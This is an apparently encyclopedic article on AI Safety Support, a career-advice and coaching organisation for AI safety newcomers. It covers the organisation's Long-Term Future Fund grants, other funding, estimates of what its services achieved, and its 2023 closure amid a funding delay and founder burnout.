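# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to AI Safety Support and the organisation's closure in 2023

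## What AI Safety Support was and who paid for it

AI Safety Support (AISS) was a small organisation that gave free career advice and practical help to people trying to enter AI safety research, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors started it in 2020. It operated almost entirely online and relied on donations and grants. It closed in 2023, when it ran out of money while waiting for a decision on an application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of its earlier funders.

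This kind of work is called field-building, which means helping other people enter a field or do research in it rather than doing the research oneself. If it succeeds, the results appear in those people's careers, often years later.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a grantmaking fund within EA Funds, a platform that pooled money from donors in the effective altruism movement. It opened in 2017 and has since closed. It made mostly small grants, many of them for AI safety. A handful of fund managers investigated applications and recommended decisions. They also scored one another's proposals, though not every manager scored every proposal. The fund's *May 2021* payout report, a public list of grants with the reasons for them, describes a grant that received the highest possible score from four of the six managers and a lower score from a fifth, while the sixth did not score it. By that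 summer the fund took applications at any time instead of in rounds, according to the *July 2021* payout report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), which covers 18 grantees and $982,469. The manager responsible for a grant wrote its entry, the grantee saw the entry before publication, and grantees could now decline to have one.

### Newcomers in 2020

Linsefors later came across a summary of the usual advice in 2020 for people who wanted to work on AI safety, which was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical researchers, and speak to AI safety researchers. The second suggestion was little help to people who didn't know any researchers. The summary surprised her because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had all had public reading guides since at least 2017,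 when she began studying the subject. She guessed that too few people knew about the guides. If she was right, newcomers needed someone to point them to the existing material more than they needed new material.

Alex Flint argued in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* that adding researchers would by default make deep work harder, much as it does in a company that keeps hiring, because most people find it difficult to ignore the noise around them. Linsefors answered in the comments that many of the newcomers were already trying to contribute. Ignoring them would produce more noise than helping them, since the pressure to build academic prestige would then steer their work, and telling them to stop would do cultural damage. Flint replied that he would help anyone who really wanted to contribute, whatever their skill, but that he worried about growth through incentives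 such as prestige. Their positions were therefore close, and AISS was doing the kind of work both approved of. Neither gave figures on how many of the people who get help go on to do useful research.

### What AISS offered

AISS had a web page from May 2020 and became an incorporated association in Australia that October. AI Safety Support (2020) announced the organisation to the effective altruism community in November. By then, one founder had spent most of their working time on it since April and the other since June. Anyone new to the field could book a call with either founder. The founders offered a better overview of the possible careers than the caller was likely to have, but did not promise answers.

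Their longest-running project was a series of online discussion days, which began in June. They held two a month, each lasting three and a half hours. The one on the second Monday was timed for Europe, Africa and the Americas, and the one on the fourth Monday for Asia, the Pacific, Europe and Africa. Each included a talk on research in progress, an icebreaker and small-group discussion, and people could present half-formed ideas or just listen. AISS also kept a shared calendar of everyone's online AI safety events and a list of study guides, research agendas and other resources.

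AISS ran the mentor matching as an experiment. Because the field was so young, it considered a third-year PhD student, or an independent researcher with a few publications, senior enough to mentor. It set no requirements for mentees but asked them to be specific about what they wanted. Sign-up for the first round closed on 30 November, and mentoring was to start in January at the earliest. A second round depended on how many people joined the first.

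Andrei Alexandru created the AI Alignment Slack, a group chat that AI Safety Support said it had helped to grow. It had channels for questions to the latest speaker, for finding study partners and for graduate school applications. The founders hoped that applicants who talked to one another might end up in the same programme.

Much of this work was directing people to things that others had made. That keeps the work cheap, but it also makes it hard to tell what effect AISS itself had.

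AISS later expanded its services. In December 2021, Shay announced in *Free health coaching for anyone working on AI safety* that a partnership with AISS and a donation from an unnamed donor had allowed her to take on many more clients. Commenters on Hepburn's *Shutting down AI Safety Support* (2023) thanked AISS for the health coaching, a newsletter, the resource list and fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. CivicGraph (2026), a website that republishes Australian charity records, describes AISS's approach as "helping instead of vetting", meaning that people did not have to prove their worth first.

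### The 2021 survey and the people who did the coaching

In early 2021 AISS ran a survey on what was holding people back from careers in AI safety. One question asked respondents for a wish list. They wanted reading lists, a course with proper quizzes, a chance to work under somebody more experienced, computing time, help with "executive function issues" and not to need a day job. Linsefors emailed her replies to everyone who had answered before 4 March and left an address, and on 28 May she published them as AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*.

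Many of her replies pointed people to something that already existed. Others were blunt, such as when she told one respondent that junior researchers generally do not get job security, and that anyone who would be made unhappy by the risk of a dead end should not do research. She told someone looking for a stepping stone with lower entry requirements that a PhD is exactly that, and that one could also apply to the LTFF for a grant. She listed only the wishes she could usefully answer, so the post does not show how much need went unmet.

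Some numbers come from *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, whose author later obtained AISS's data. The groups were small, with 38 people from industry and 27 from academia on one question, and 89 from industry and 31 from academia on another. Academics asked more often for reading lists, overviews and project ideas. People in industry cared more about jobs, internships, fellowships, credentials and, to the analyst's surprise, funding. The analysis does not give the total number of responses.

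Linsefors added in the comments that AISS had spread the survey as widely as it could, and that about half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. She inferred that share from when the answers arrived. She also remembered that "something in the range 20%-70%" of respondents had asked for help or resources that already existed but that they didn't know about. This estimate is too unreliable to base a budget on, because the range is wide, she was recalling it from memory, and the respondents were volunteers. Still, even the low end would mean that one in five respondents needed to be told about existing help, which wouldn't require a new programme.

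Linsefors wrote that she never analysed the data herself because she had to leave AISS a few months later, in bad circumstances that were not the fault of anyone working there. She did not say when she left, but she was still writing on AISS's behalf at the end of May 2021, so it was probably between June and December of that year. She continued some of the work, and mentions in a later comment that she is updating AISS's resource list.

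Hepburn continued the one-to-one calls, and Frances Lorenz also coached people. In undated comments, she speaks for AISS as "we" and says it coached undergraduates looking for research positions, software engineers and research scientists who wanted to move into the field, and independent researchers or community-builders considering applying for funding. She talked people through decisions such as whether to go to graduate school, and encouraged others to send her anyone who might benefit.

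### The project's money and the charity's money

At the start, the founders asked for small regular donations through Patreon and Ko-fi, and mentioned that a larger gift they had expected was late. Institutional money came later. Funders' databases generally use the name "AI Safety Support" for both AISS, the advice and community project, and AI Safety Support Ltd, the Australian charity that hosted AISS and other projects. When Hepburn announced the closure, he said that AISS was pausing indefinitely but the charity would go on supporting several other projects.

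According to CivicGraph, the charity's revenue rose from $154,000 in 2021 to $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023, presumably in Australian dollars. In 2023 it gave out $4.7 million in grants, all but $131,000 of it abroad, and had net assets of $27,000. *AI Safety Support Ltd* (2026), a second CivicGraph profile, lists the staff as 2.3 full-time equivalents. Most of the growth in revenue was money the charity passed on to others, rather than growth in its own small advice service.

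The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $200,000 for AISS's general support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Six recommenders each specified the value of giving successive amounts to each applicant. The two funders then decided how far to defer to each recommender and could make final adjustments. This process favours applicants that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone finds acceptable. One of the recommenders, Oliver Habryka, was also an LTFF fund manager, and Tallinn gave the LTFF $675,000 in the same round. The two institutions that backed AISS in 2021 were therefore not wholly independent judges of it.

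The LTFF followed with its own first grant in July 2021, which gave Hepburn $25,000 for six months' salary. Bergal and colleagues name the grantee as "AISS Inc". In 2022 the LTFF made a second grant connected with AISS, for $80,000.

In May of that year AISS also got $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund had launched publicly that February to make grants and investments for humanity's long-term prospects. *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, cites the Future Fund's grants list for the amount.

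Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, made far larger grants to "AI Safety Support". It recommended $1,538,000 in November 2022 and recorded another grant, of $1,240,840, the following June. Both were for MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers and was at first run with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Further MATS grants went to the charity after AISS had stopped. One appears in the records of Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Two more appear in Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024).

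| Funder | Date | Amount (US$) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2021 | 200,000 | General support of AISS |
| Long-Term Future Fund | July 2021 | 25,000 | Six months' salary for Hepburn |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2022 | 80,000 | Work connected with AISS |
| FTX Future Fund | May 2022 | 200,000 | Grant to AISS |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | 1,538,000 | MATS, third cohort |
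| Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | 1,240,840 | MATS, fourth cohort |
| Open Philanthropy, with Good Ventures | November 2023 | 732,631 | MATS, winter 2023–24 |
| Open Philanthropy | May 2024 | 2,381,609 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 |
| Open Philanthropy, with Good Ventures | October 2024 | 709,567 | MATS extension |

The first four rows come to $505,000 and the MATS rows to about $6.6 million. Open Philanthropy gave the MATS money for that programme's talks, workshops, research mentorship and scholars, so AISS could not properly have spent it on Hepburn's calls. More than half of the MATS money, $3.8 million, dates from after AISS closed. The column's total therefore makes AISS look richer than it was. The programme also had another channel for its funding, as MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as its fiscal sponsor until 2024.

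MATS could have helped to pay for AISS through a fee, since fiscal sponsors often keep a percentage of the money they administer. Such a fee might have gone towards coaching, but the grant descriptions mention none, and the charity's surplus in 2023 was only about $30,000.

A grant's stated purpose is therefore a better guide than the recipient's name to whether the money was for AISS. Tallinn's $200,000 was for AISS but went to Rethink Charity, which already collected tax-deductible donations on AISS's behalf. The MATS grants went to a charity called AI Safety Support but were for something else.

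The evidence does not show that FTX's collapse in November 2022 caused AISS to close. The EA Forum page lists the $200,000 as money AISS had received by July 2022, four months before the collapse. Open Philanthropy later spent $753,162 on career transitions for individuals whose Future Fund grants were affected by the collapse, but its page does not name AISS. Hepburn does not mention FTX in his closing notice or in his replies to people who asked him there what had gone wrong.

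## What the two LTFF grants bought and how the results were judged

### Six months' salary for Hepburn

The LTFF's first grant, of $25,000, paid for Hepburn's time. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who was then one of the fund's managers, explained it in four sentences in the July 2021 payout report by Bergal and colleagues. The money was meant to let Hepburn keep giving one-to-one support to newcomers, see AISS through a transition, and have some funded time to consider what he should do next.

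Hubinger thought Hepburn was doing good work for people trying to get into AI safety. AISS's future was unclear, and Hepburn expected that without funding he would probably have to get a day job, which would have disappointed Hubinger. The grant was therefore meant to support Hepburn whatever happened to AISS. Hubinger had no strong view on exactly what Hepburn should do, and thought he would also suit other operations roles. But he considered Hepburn motivated, competent and sympathetic to the fund's aims, and wanted him to have time to work out what to do for himself.

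So although the payout report names "AISS Inc" as the grantee, the grant was a bet on Hepburn. If AISS had folded that autumn and Hepburn had gone to run operations at another safety organisation, the grant would still have done what Hubinger wanted. AISS's survival until 2023 and its closure are therefore both poor tests of whether the $25,000 grant succeeded.

Hubinger backed other people in the same batch on similar grounds. He recommended $27,645 in master's fees for Andrei Alexandru, apparently the same person who had started the AI Alignment Slack. He explained that he favours most applications from committed people who want to learn machine learning, and that he had seen no strongly negative signs. He was more critical of a $100,000 grant to Aryeh Englander, who wanted to go half-time at Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory while doing a PhD. He called it "quite marginal" and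 listed reasons it might turn out to be a bad idea, but he listed none for Hepburn's grant. Grantees could read their entries before publication, which may have softened some of the entries, but managers could still express doubts, as Hubinger did about Englander's grant.

The pay was modest, at about $4,200 a month. The fund paid James Bernardi roughly $3,500 a month for eight months of technical research, and Thomas Moynihan roughly $4,600 a month to write a book while he waited for another funder's money.

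The weakest part of Hubinger's case is the claim that Hepburn would have taken a day job without the grant, which Hubinger presented as Hepburn's own forecast. Hubinger does not mention the $200,000 for AISS from Jaan Tallinn, which dates from the first half of the same year. Perhaps the money had not arrived, or AISS had already committed it to other costs. Linsefors left at around this time, which may also explain why the future was unclear. If AISS could have paid Hepburn out of Tallinn's money, the LTFF's grant changed less than Hubinger thought.

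Hepburn's later work can be partly checked. The six-month period that began in July 2021 ended in January 2022. The EA Forum's page about AISS lists posts by Hepburn about feedback and applications that winter, and one from January 2023 announcing a website called aisafety.training. After AISS he moved to a new project, Ashgro. He stayed in the field, which is most of what Hubinger hoped for, though money from Tallinn and the FTX Future Fund probably helped to keep him there.

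Hubinger did not say what Hepburn would have to show at the end of the six months. Adam Gleave, another fund manager, came closer to doing so in the same batch, when he renewed the funding of Joe Collman, an independent researcher, with $35,000. Gleave noted that Collman had produced limited tangible output so far and said he would give concrete output more weight next time. The fund could have given an advice service a similar warning, for instance by saying it would want to know how many people had called and what they did afterwards.

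### Health coaching for people already in the field

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the second grant as $80,000 to JJ Hepburn, decided in February 2022, for health coaching "to optimise the health and wellbeing, and thus capacity/productivity" of people working on AI safety. This line in a table is the only public explanation of the grant. The sum was more than twice the fund's average of about $37,000 for the period, but the grant was not among the 15 of 327 that received a longer write-up. The name of the manager who investigated it and the reasons for approving it are not public.

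The wording closely matches the offer of health coaching that Shay had posted on 14 December 2021. Anyone working on AI safety could book a free 15-minute introductory call and then have free regular sessions. Shay helped with sleep, stress, energy, focus, motivation, nutrition, exercise and ergonomics. She gave clients guidance and resources, and held them accountable for the changes they had decided to make. She was not a doctor and did not diagnose or treat anything.

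Shay had already been coaching people in AI safety for some time without charge. The unnamed donor who paid for her extra hours was probably someone other than the LTFF, because her post came about two months before the fund's decision. The LTFF probably extended or enlarged the existing service later.

If that is right, the LTFF can take credit only for the coaching that the first donor's money would not have funded. Caleb Parikh, another of the fund's managers, described a similar problem in his write-up of a grant to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a workshop in Japan. Organisations with flexible funding have an incentive to show funders their most attractive project. Once a funder pays for it, the organisation can move its own money to something the funder would have liked less. Because of this and other doubts about Conjecture, Parikh treated the workshop as about a quarter as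 cost-effective as he otherwise would have, though he did not claim that the discount was reliable. AISS also had flexible money, since Tallinn's grant was for general support, so the health coaching should get some discount for the same reason. Its size would depend on AISS's finances that year.

The theory behind the grant was that a coach would get a researcher to change some habits, the researcher's health would improve, better health would yield more or better hours of work, and those hours would go into useful safety research. The LTFF funded other kinds of support on much the same theory. In June 2022 it gave $78,000 for a personal assistant shared by researchers at two organisations, and $84,000 for a year of executive and research assistance for two researchers. One can at least ask those two researchers whether they got more done. Shay's clients could come from anywhere in the field,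 so the benefit was spread over more people and was harder to detect.

The fund raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. Asya Bergal, its chair, estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. The fund made the health coaching grant in that period, but the grant's rating is not public, so it is unclear whether the new bar would have excluded it.

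### Why the public totals disagree

The EA Forum's page on AISS lists only $25,000 from EA Funds. Its funding paragraph describes the position "as of July 2022" and takes the figure from the LTFF's 2021 payout report. The fund did not publish its report on early 2022 until 2023. The page's edit history shows that somebody later changed "is" to "was" and added the closure, but left the sums unchanged. The coaching grant would have been easy to miss anyway, because the LTFF listed it under Hepburn's name rather than AISS's.

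The two grants total $105,000, but AISS may have received more from the fund. Of the grantees in Bergal and colleagues' 2023 report, 52 asked the fund not to include public reports on their grants, which totalled $1.41 million. Other entries are anonymous, including a $32,568 grant described as "AI safety field-building", also from February 2022. Nothing connects that grant with AISS, but a search by name would miss any anonymous grant AISS did receive.

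### What users said

Three anonymous clients recommended Shay in her announcement. One said her questions brought clarity and led to clear action. Another had had fatigue and joint problems for about two years and had made almost no progress with doctors. This client was still not fully healthy but now had "a solid grasp" of what had been going wrong, and was glad to hand over much of the thinking. The third had been working with her for several months on chronic knee pain.

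These testimonials are good evidence that some people found the sessions worth their time. Shay published them before the LTFF made its grant, so they are not results of it, and she presumably chose which ones to include. All three clients talk about their health or their motives, and none mentions getting more research done, so the later steps of the theory have to be inferred. That inference is reasonable for somebody with two years of fatigue. People also tend to look for help when they feel worst, and some of them would have improved anyway, but that explanation fits a bad month of sleep better than a complaint that had lasted for two years.

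In July 2023, people praised AISS in comments under Hepburn's closing notice. One person who had used several of its services said its page of links was a favourite guide to what existed in the field. Another called AISS "beloved and valuable" and asked what had gone wrong.

The most substantial tribute said AISS had filled gaps left by other organisations, offering newcomers a friendly person to talk to, information, coaching and help with fiscal sponsorship. The commenter thought this mattered most to people without close connections to the field's inner circles, and that the need was less obvious to those inside them. If so, funders would tend to undervalue the service, since fund managers already know many researchers and don't need introductions. The commenter's view fits Linsefors's recollection that many survey respondents had asked for things that already existed. But the commenter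 was a warm supporter of AISS, and also welcomed AI Safety Quest, a grassroots group that was taking over several of AISS's main duties. To the extent that volunteers could do the same work, AISS's own contribution was smaller.

Only one commenter named a decision the closure might change. This person had discussed with AISS whether it could become a UK work visa sponsor within a year or two, and was now less sure about moving to the UK. The plan had not got far enough for AISS to sponsor anyone.

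Nobody who commented on the closure notice criticised AISS's services, as one would expect of a farewell. People who had a dull call in 2021 and forgot about it were unlikely to say so two years later. Hepburn noticed the same bias in what people say about the LTFF. After he announced the closure, he began to hear about many more bad experiences with the fund that people had not posted publicly, and he remarked that it was no one's job to collect them.

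Nobody appears to have published a count of Hepburn's calls, a survey of the people who made them or a study of what they went on to do, and the same is true of the health coaching. *Free Habit Change Coaching*, from another provider, Overcome, reports an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 over 3,348 sessions. Similar figures from AISS would have shown how much it was doing and whether clients were happy, but not whether the sessions helped them.

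The LTFF sometimes revisited its old grants. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, had recommended $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting website, in the same month as the health coaching grant. By June 2023 he thought the team was doing as well as he had expected or somewhat better, but he had become more confused about the grant's value, partly because money had become scarcer. Zhang could look at Manifold's public product, whereas a career call leaves nothing for a fund manager to inspect unless somebody later contacts the person who was advised. The LTFF is unlikely to do that now, as EA Funds has closed it and started a Transformative AI Fund in its place, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

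### What a call cost, and what it might have changed

Without a call count, the cost per call can only be estimated by assuming a number of calls. If Hepburn held ten calls a week for 24 weeks, taking two weeks off in six months, he held 240 calls, and $25,000 comes to about $104 per call. At five calls a week the figure is $208, and at twenty it is $52. These estimates assign the whole salary to the calls, although the grant was also for AISS's transition and for Hepburn to think about what to do next.

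$104 is not much for an hour or so with someone who knows the field. Whether it was good value depends on the counterfactual, that is, on what would have happened without the call. For newcomers who want to become researchers, the sum looks like this:

*additional researchers = callers × share who become researchers × share of those who would not have done so otherwise*

Suppose, again for illustration, that the 240 calls were with 240 different people and that 5% of them became safety researchers. That would be 12 researchers at about $2,100 each. If half of them would have become researchers anyway, the grant produced six additional researchers at about $4,200 each. If eleven would have, it produced one for $25,000, slightly less than the LTFF paid towards Alexandru's master's degree. If all twelve would have, it produced none. Even a perfect log of Hepburn's calls would not show how many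 would have become researchers anyway.

AISS's callers could also have used public reading guides or careers advice from 80,000 Hours, and some would eventually have met a researcher who told them the same things. The people most likely to succeed were probably also the most likely to manage without AISS. But Hepburn may have saved some of them months of undirected effort, which the formula doesn't count. It also doesn't count good advice to stay out of the field, such as Linsefors's warning about dead ends, which may save somebody a wasted year.

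Displacement weakens the case for AISS's impact. Parikh wrote of the LTFF's $316,000 grant to MATS in June 2022 that the programme received many more qualified applicants than it had places for. If a call with Hepburn helped someone get a place, another qualified person missed out, and the field gained only the difference between the two people's contributions.

MATS was also easier to evaluate, because a programme that turns away qualified applicants can compare them with the ones it accepts. AISS talked to anyone who booked, and Shay advertised "plenty of availability", so neither had a group of similar people who had asked for help and not got it. An inexpensive alternative was to ask callers beforehand what they planned to do and ask again a year later. The answers would have been rough, since people are bad at judging what they would otherwise have done, but they could have shown which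 callers changed course and which had already applied to graduate school.

The health coaching can be judged by how much research time it added. In September 2022 the LTFF paid an anonymous grantee $80,000 for a year of full-time alignment research. To match that, the coaching had to add about one year of equally good work across all of Shay's clients. If there were 20 clients for a year, each had to gain 5%, or two hours in a 40-hour week, after subtracting the time spent in sessions. That is easy to believe for a researcher too fatigued to work properly, but much harder for one who slept well and had only a minor problem, such as an uncomfortable chair. There is no public record of how many clients Shay had or how unwell they were when they started.

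## How AI Safety Support ran out of money in 2023

Some time after its 2022 grants, AISS applied to the LTFF again. Neither Hepburn nor the fund has published the date or amount of the application. Hepburn says the wait was long, but its exact length is unknown. The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, according to Bergal and colleagues.

Hepburn announced the launch of aisafety.training on 17 January 2023. At some point in the next six months, AISS ran out of money and stopped work while the application was still undecided. Hepburn announced the closure on 30 July in a short notice on the EA Forum.

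He called it "an indefinite pause" and said AISS had already been paused for a while. It might reopen, possibly with somebody else running it. Lack of funding was part of the reason but not all of it, and he was not looking for offers of money. He posted without a fuller explanation because he expected he would never post anything if he waited to write one.

### Why Hepburn no longer wanted the money

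A reader asked in the comments whether he had burnt out or run out of funds. "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds," he replied. AISS had run out of money while waiting for the LTFF. Even if somebody had paid for everything until AISS next needed funding, by then he would not have wanted to still be running it. When another reader suggested a different funding platform, he said that funding wouldn't help at that point.

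Another commenter believed that lack of funding was the whole reason, and added that a project is hard to restart once the money stops because unpaid people tend to quit and move on.

The two accounts are compatible if the shortage caused the exhaustion, and Hepburn's later notes, *Uncommon career advice*, suggest that this is roughly what happened. He lost sleep while waiting for a decision on his application, though he knew that the person handling it was probably overwhelmed too. He worried about when to follow up again, since he didn't want to seem pushy to the person deciding whether he kept his job. At some point he gave up without realising it. He also writes that not wanting to be an applicant again was a core part of his decision to close the organisation.

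A prompt grant would therefore probably have kept AISS open until the money ran out, and perhaps longer, because the wait was part of what had discouraged him from applying. A grant in August would have kept it open for one more funding period at most, unless he had used the time to find a successor.

Other funders besides the LTFF might have supported AISS. Hepburn mentions in the same notes that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported him in one round but not in a later one, which he thought fair given the newer projects it had chosen. He gives no dates and does not say whether the unsuccessful application was for AISS. Another possible funder was Lightspeed Grants, which gave out about $10 million in a round at around this time. Hepburn later praised its communication with applicants but does not say whether AISS applied.

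### The donor who waited for the LTFF

Hepburn talked, probably in July, to an individual donor who could have funded AISS for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF still had not decided. The donor assumed that the fund had enough money and was silent because it had concerns about AISS that outsiders did not know about.

A few days after posting the closure notice, Hepburn found out that the LTFF had been short of money. He thought the fund would already have rejected AISS if it had been below the normal bar. If he had known about the shortage in July, he could have told the donor, which he believed would have helped both AISS and the LTFF.

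The donor's reasoning was sensible given what they knew. A specialist fund sees references and past results that an individual donor usually doesn't. If a fund that normally answers in a month has said nothing for much longer, it may well have found a problem. The fund's public figures might not have corrected the mistake either. In August, a reader of the EA Forum cited the fund's statistics page, which showed about $2 million in the bank, as evidence that the fund was not short of money. A fund manager replied that the figure was out of date because the fund had promised some grants it had not yet paid.

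Hepburn is the only source for this account, and the donor remains anonymous. That the donor "could have" funded AISS doesn't mean they would have, since people who hesitate over a large gift often have more than one reason. But if the lack of a decision was the main obstacle, one accurate sentence from the LTFF might have secured AISS a year's budget. Hepburn might still have left at the end of that year, but he would have had twelve months to hand AISS over to someone else.

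### The fund's own shortage

Applications to the LTFF rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. The number of people assessing them had not kept up. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh, and most of the fund managers had other jobs. One fund manager later admitted that the fund had become unreliable at answering time-sensitive applications.

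The fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, then raised it again because it was worried about its own finances. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022 but was replacing its fixed grants with a temporary offer to match other people's donations. Those donations had been falling, partly because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly. The fund's managers also blamed the collapse of FTX, which had left many other organisations looking for money. FTX's collapse may therefore have contributed indirectly to AISS's closure by leaving its next funder with less money.

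On 3 July 2023 the LTFF had $992,870 in reserve. It had spent an average of about $1 million a month from March to May. Its runway can be worked out in the same way as a grantee's:

*runway = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)*

The LTFF had enough money to last about 30 days with no income, or about 34 days with the $120,000 a month it expected from ordinary donors. It was probably closer to running out of money than many of its applicants were, though it had better prospects of raising more.

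The fund responded by putting on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants above its bar. If those grants also made up 40% of its spending, which is only a guess, the hold extended its runway to about two months. Applicants' chances of getting funded fell sharply. If applications were as good in mid-2023 as in early 2022, then of every 100 that the fund would have financed in early 2022, the bar set at the end of that year would have excluded 28 and the hold would have paused about 29 more, leaving 43.

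Hepburn's reasoning implies that AISS's application was among those held, which is the most likely explanation for its wait. A shortage would also hurt projects that help newcomers the most, because helping to produce another good applicant is less useful when a funder already has more than it can pay for. An LTFF grantee who passed on talk among grantmakers that summer thought that training and recruitment grants now made much less sense to them.

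The hold may not explain the whole delay, however. The fund did not publish the date the hold began, and AISS had been on pause "for a while" by the end of July. If Hepburn applied in the winter or early spring, the usual 29 days would have passed while the LTFF was still spending $1 million a month. In that case, the first part of the wait was probably due to overwork or to a manager who found the application hard to judge. Nobody at the fund appears to have explained publicly what happened to AISS's application.

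The fund could have afforded a small stopgap grant. A grant of $25,000, the amount Hepburn received in 2021, would have used about 2.5% of the reserves on 3 July. But other small applicants on hold could have made the same argument, and paying them all would have defeated the purpose of the hold.

### When applicants could have known

On 2 August 2023, less than three days after Hepburn's notice, Parikh, posting as calebp (2023), made the LTFF's funding shortfall public in *EA Funds organisational update*. He estimated that the fund could productively spend $1 million a month but would by default receive about $360,000, including Open Philanthropy's match of $2 for every $1 from the public. That left a gap of $3.84 million over six months.

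His update did not mention the hold. Bergal and colleagues disclosed it in their payout report, which refers to the update and so cannot have come out before it. Before the report came out, a well-connected applicant might have heard that the fund was short of money. The grantee who passed on the grantmakers' talk had heard, but Hepburn, who was in Australia, apparently had not.

Even after the report came out, some applicants did not know whether the hold affected them. One who had applied at the end of April wrote that, after about four months, they had received neither a rejection nor a notice of the hold, and that the fund had not answered two emails. The fund apologised for missing the emails and sent an explanation. AISS was therefore not the only applicant left unsure about its application, and the fund had no reliable system for telling applicants about delays.

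On 3 August, after AISS had closed, Hepburn commented under Parikh's update that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to shut AISS down. He also said he respected the constraints that EA Funds staff worked under. Parikh, a fund manager, replied 36 minutes later. He said he was sorry that Hepburn had had a negative experience, invited feedback, and mentioned that he had also emailed him. Parikh did not discuss the application in public.

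The worst of the shortage was over within weeks. On 29 August, Linch and calebp (2023) appealed for donations to the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, wrote in the appeal that only a lack of money was holding up good grants. Many were for participants in MATS who wanted to continue their research. AISS was therefore competing for the same limited funding with graduates of a programme that AISS's host charity supported.

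By 13 September, 45 days after Hepburn's notice, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, or $3.3 million with the matching money. Linchuan Zhang, the manager who posts as Linch, considered the fund no longer very short of money for the next six months, but thought it could still make good use of more. Bergal had expected to make "several" of the held grants once the fundraising was done, so AISS would have had a fair chance of a grant, though no guarantee, if it had lasted until the autumn.

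### What continued after AISS

AI Safety Support Ltd kept its other projects, including MATS. The AI Alignment Slack stayed open too. Hepburn saw no need to close it, since moderating it took little work, but he wanted someone else to take it over.

The resource list also remained available after the organisation closed. Linsefors maintains it sporadically and last updated it on 13 December 2024. It still includes AISS, with the note "that's us!", and recommends the Slack for discussion and job openings. By late 2026 the list, which is mainly meant to show newcomers what currently exists, was almost two years out of date.

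Hepburn went on to Ashgro, a registered US charity that provides fiscal sponsorship to AI safety projects. It receives grants for its clients and handles their accounting, expenses and personnel matters. In a testimonial on Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of one client, the website AI Safety Info, credits Ashgro with making the project possible. Hepburn has advertised for an operations associate at Ashgro.

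Ashgro also earns its money differently from AISS, typically charging 5% to 10% of a project's revenue. To earn $105,000, the total of the LTFF's two listed grants, it would need clients with a combined revenue of about $1 million to $2 million. Those clients still depend on grants, but one funder's slow decision is less likely to stop Ashgro altogether. Ashgro was apparently still operating in 2026, as *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists it among the available services.

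Other groups took up the advice calls. For people who feel overwhelmed, Linsefors lists AI Safety Quest, the volunteer group that was already taking over some of AISS's work when AISS closed. For machine learning professionals, she lists Arkose, a non-profit with a team of three and money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, Arkose described calls of 30 to 45 minutes, after which its staff could introduce callers to mentors and support them for up to six months.

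Arkose offered more follow-up than AISS had advertised in 2020, but to fewer kinds of people. It accepted professors, PhD students, and researchers and engineers in industry, and turned away people without machine learning experience. An undergraduate or career changer who could once have booked a call with Hepburn would have had to go to AI Safety Quest or a general careers service. Both services were on Linsefors's list at the end of 2024, but it is less certain that either still offered calls in 2026.

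Nobody appears to have restarted AISS, and anyone who tried could no longer apply to the LTFF, which has also closed. The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it closed. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* set out a plan for the LTFF's managers to direct the spending of up to three-quarters of that balance, with the rest used to start a new AI fund.

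## What to tell applicants and other donors while a decision is pending

Hepburn wanted better communication from the LTFF more than he wanted faster decisions. In *Uncommon career advice* he argues that uncertainty hurts applicants more than a long wait does. He thinks someone who expects an answer in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than someone who expects it in 90 days and gets it in 85. On day 31 the first person doesn't know whether the answer will come tomorrow or in three months. The second person waits 50 days longer but knows from the start how much money they need to cover the wait and when to look for other funding.

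Telling applicants when to expect a decision can only help so much. An answer on day 85, even if it arrives on time, doesn't save an organisation with 60 days of money left. But the organisation would know on day one that it needed another funder.

### Why an average doesn't help

Hepburn thinks publishing typical response times makes things worse. If the median is 30 days and an applicant is on day 35, they still can't tell whether to send a reminder. He compares this to a taxi app that shows the average wait worldwide over the past year but no map of where the driver is.

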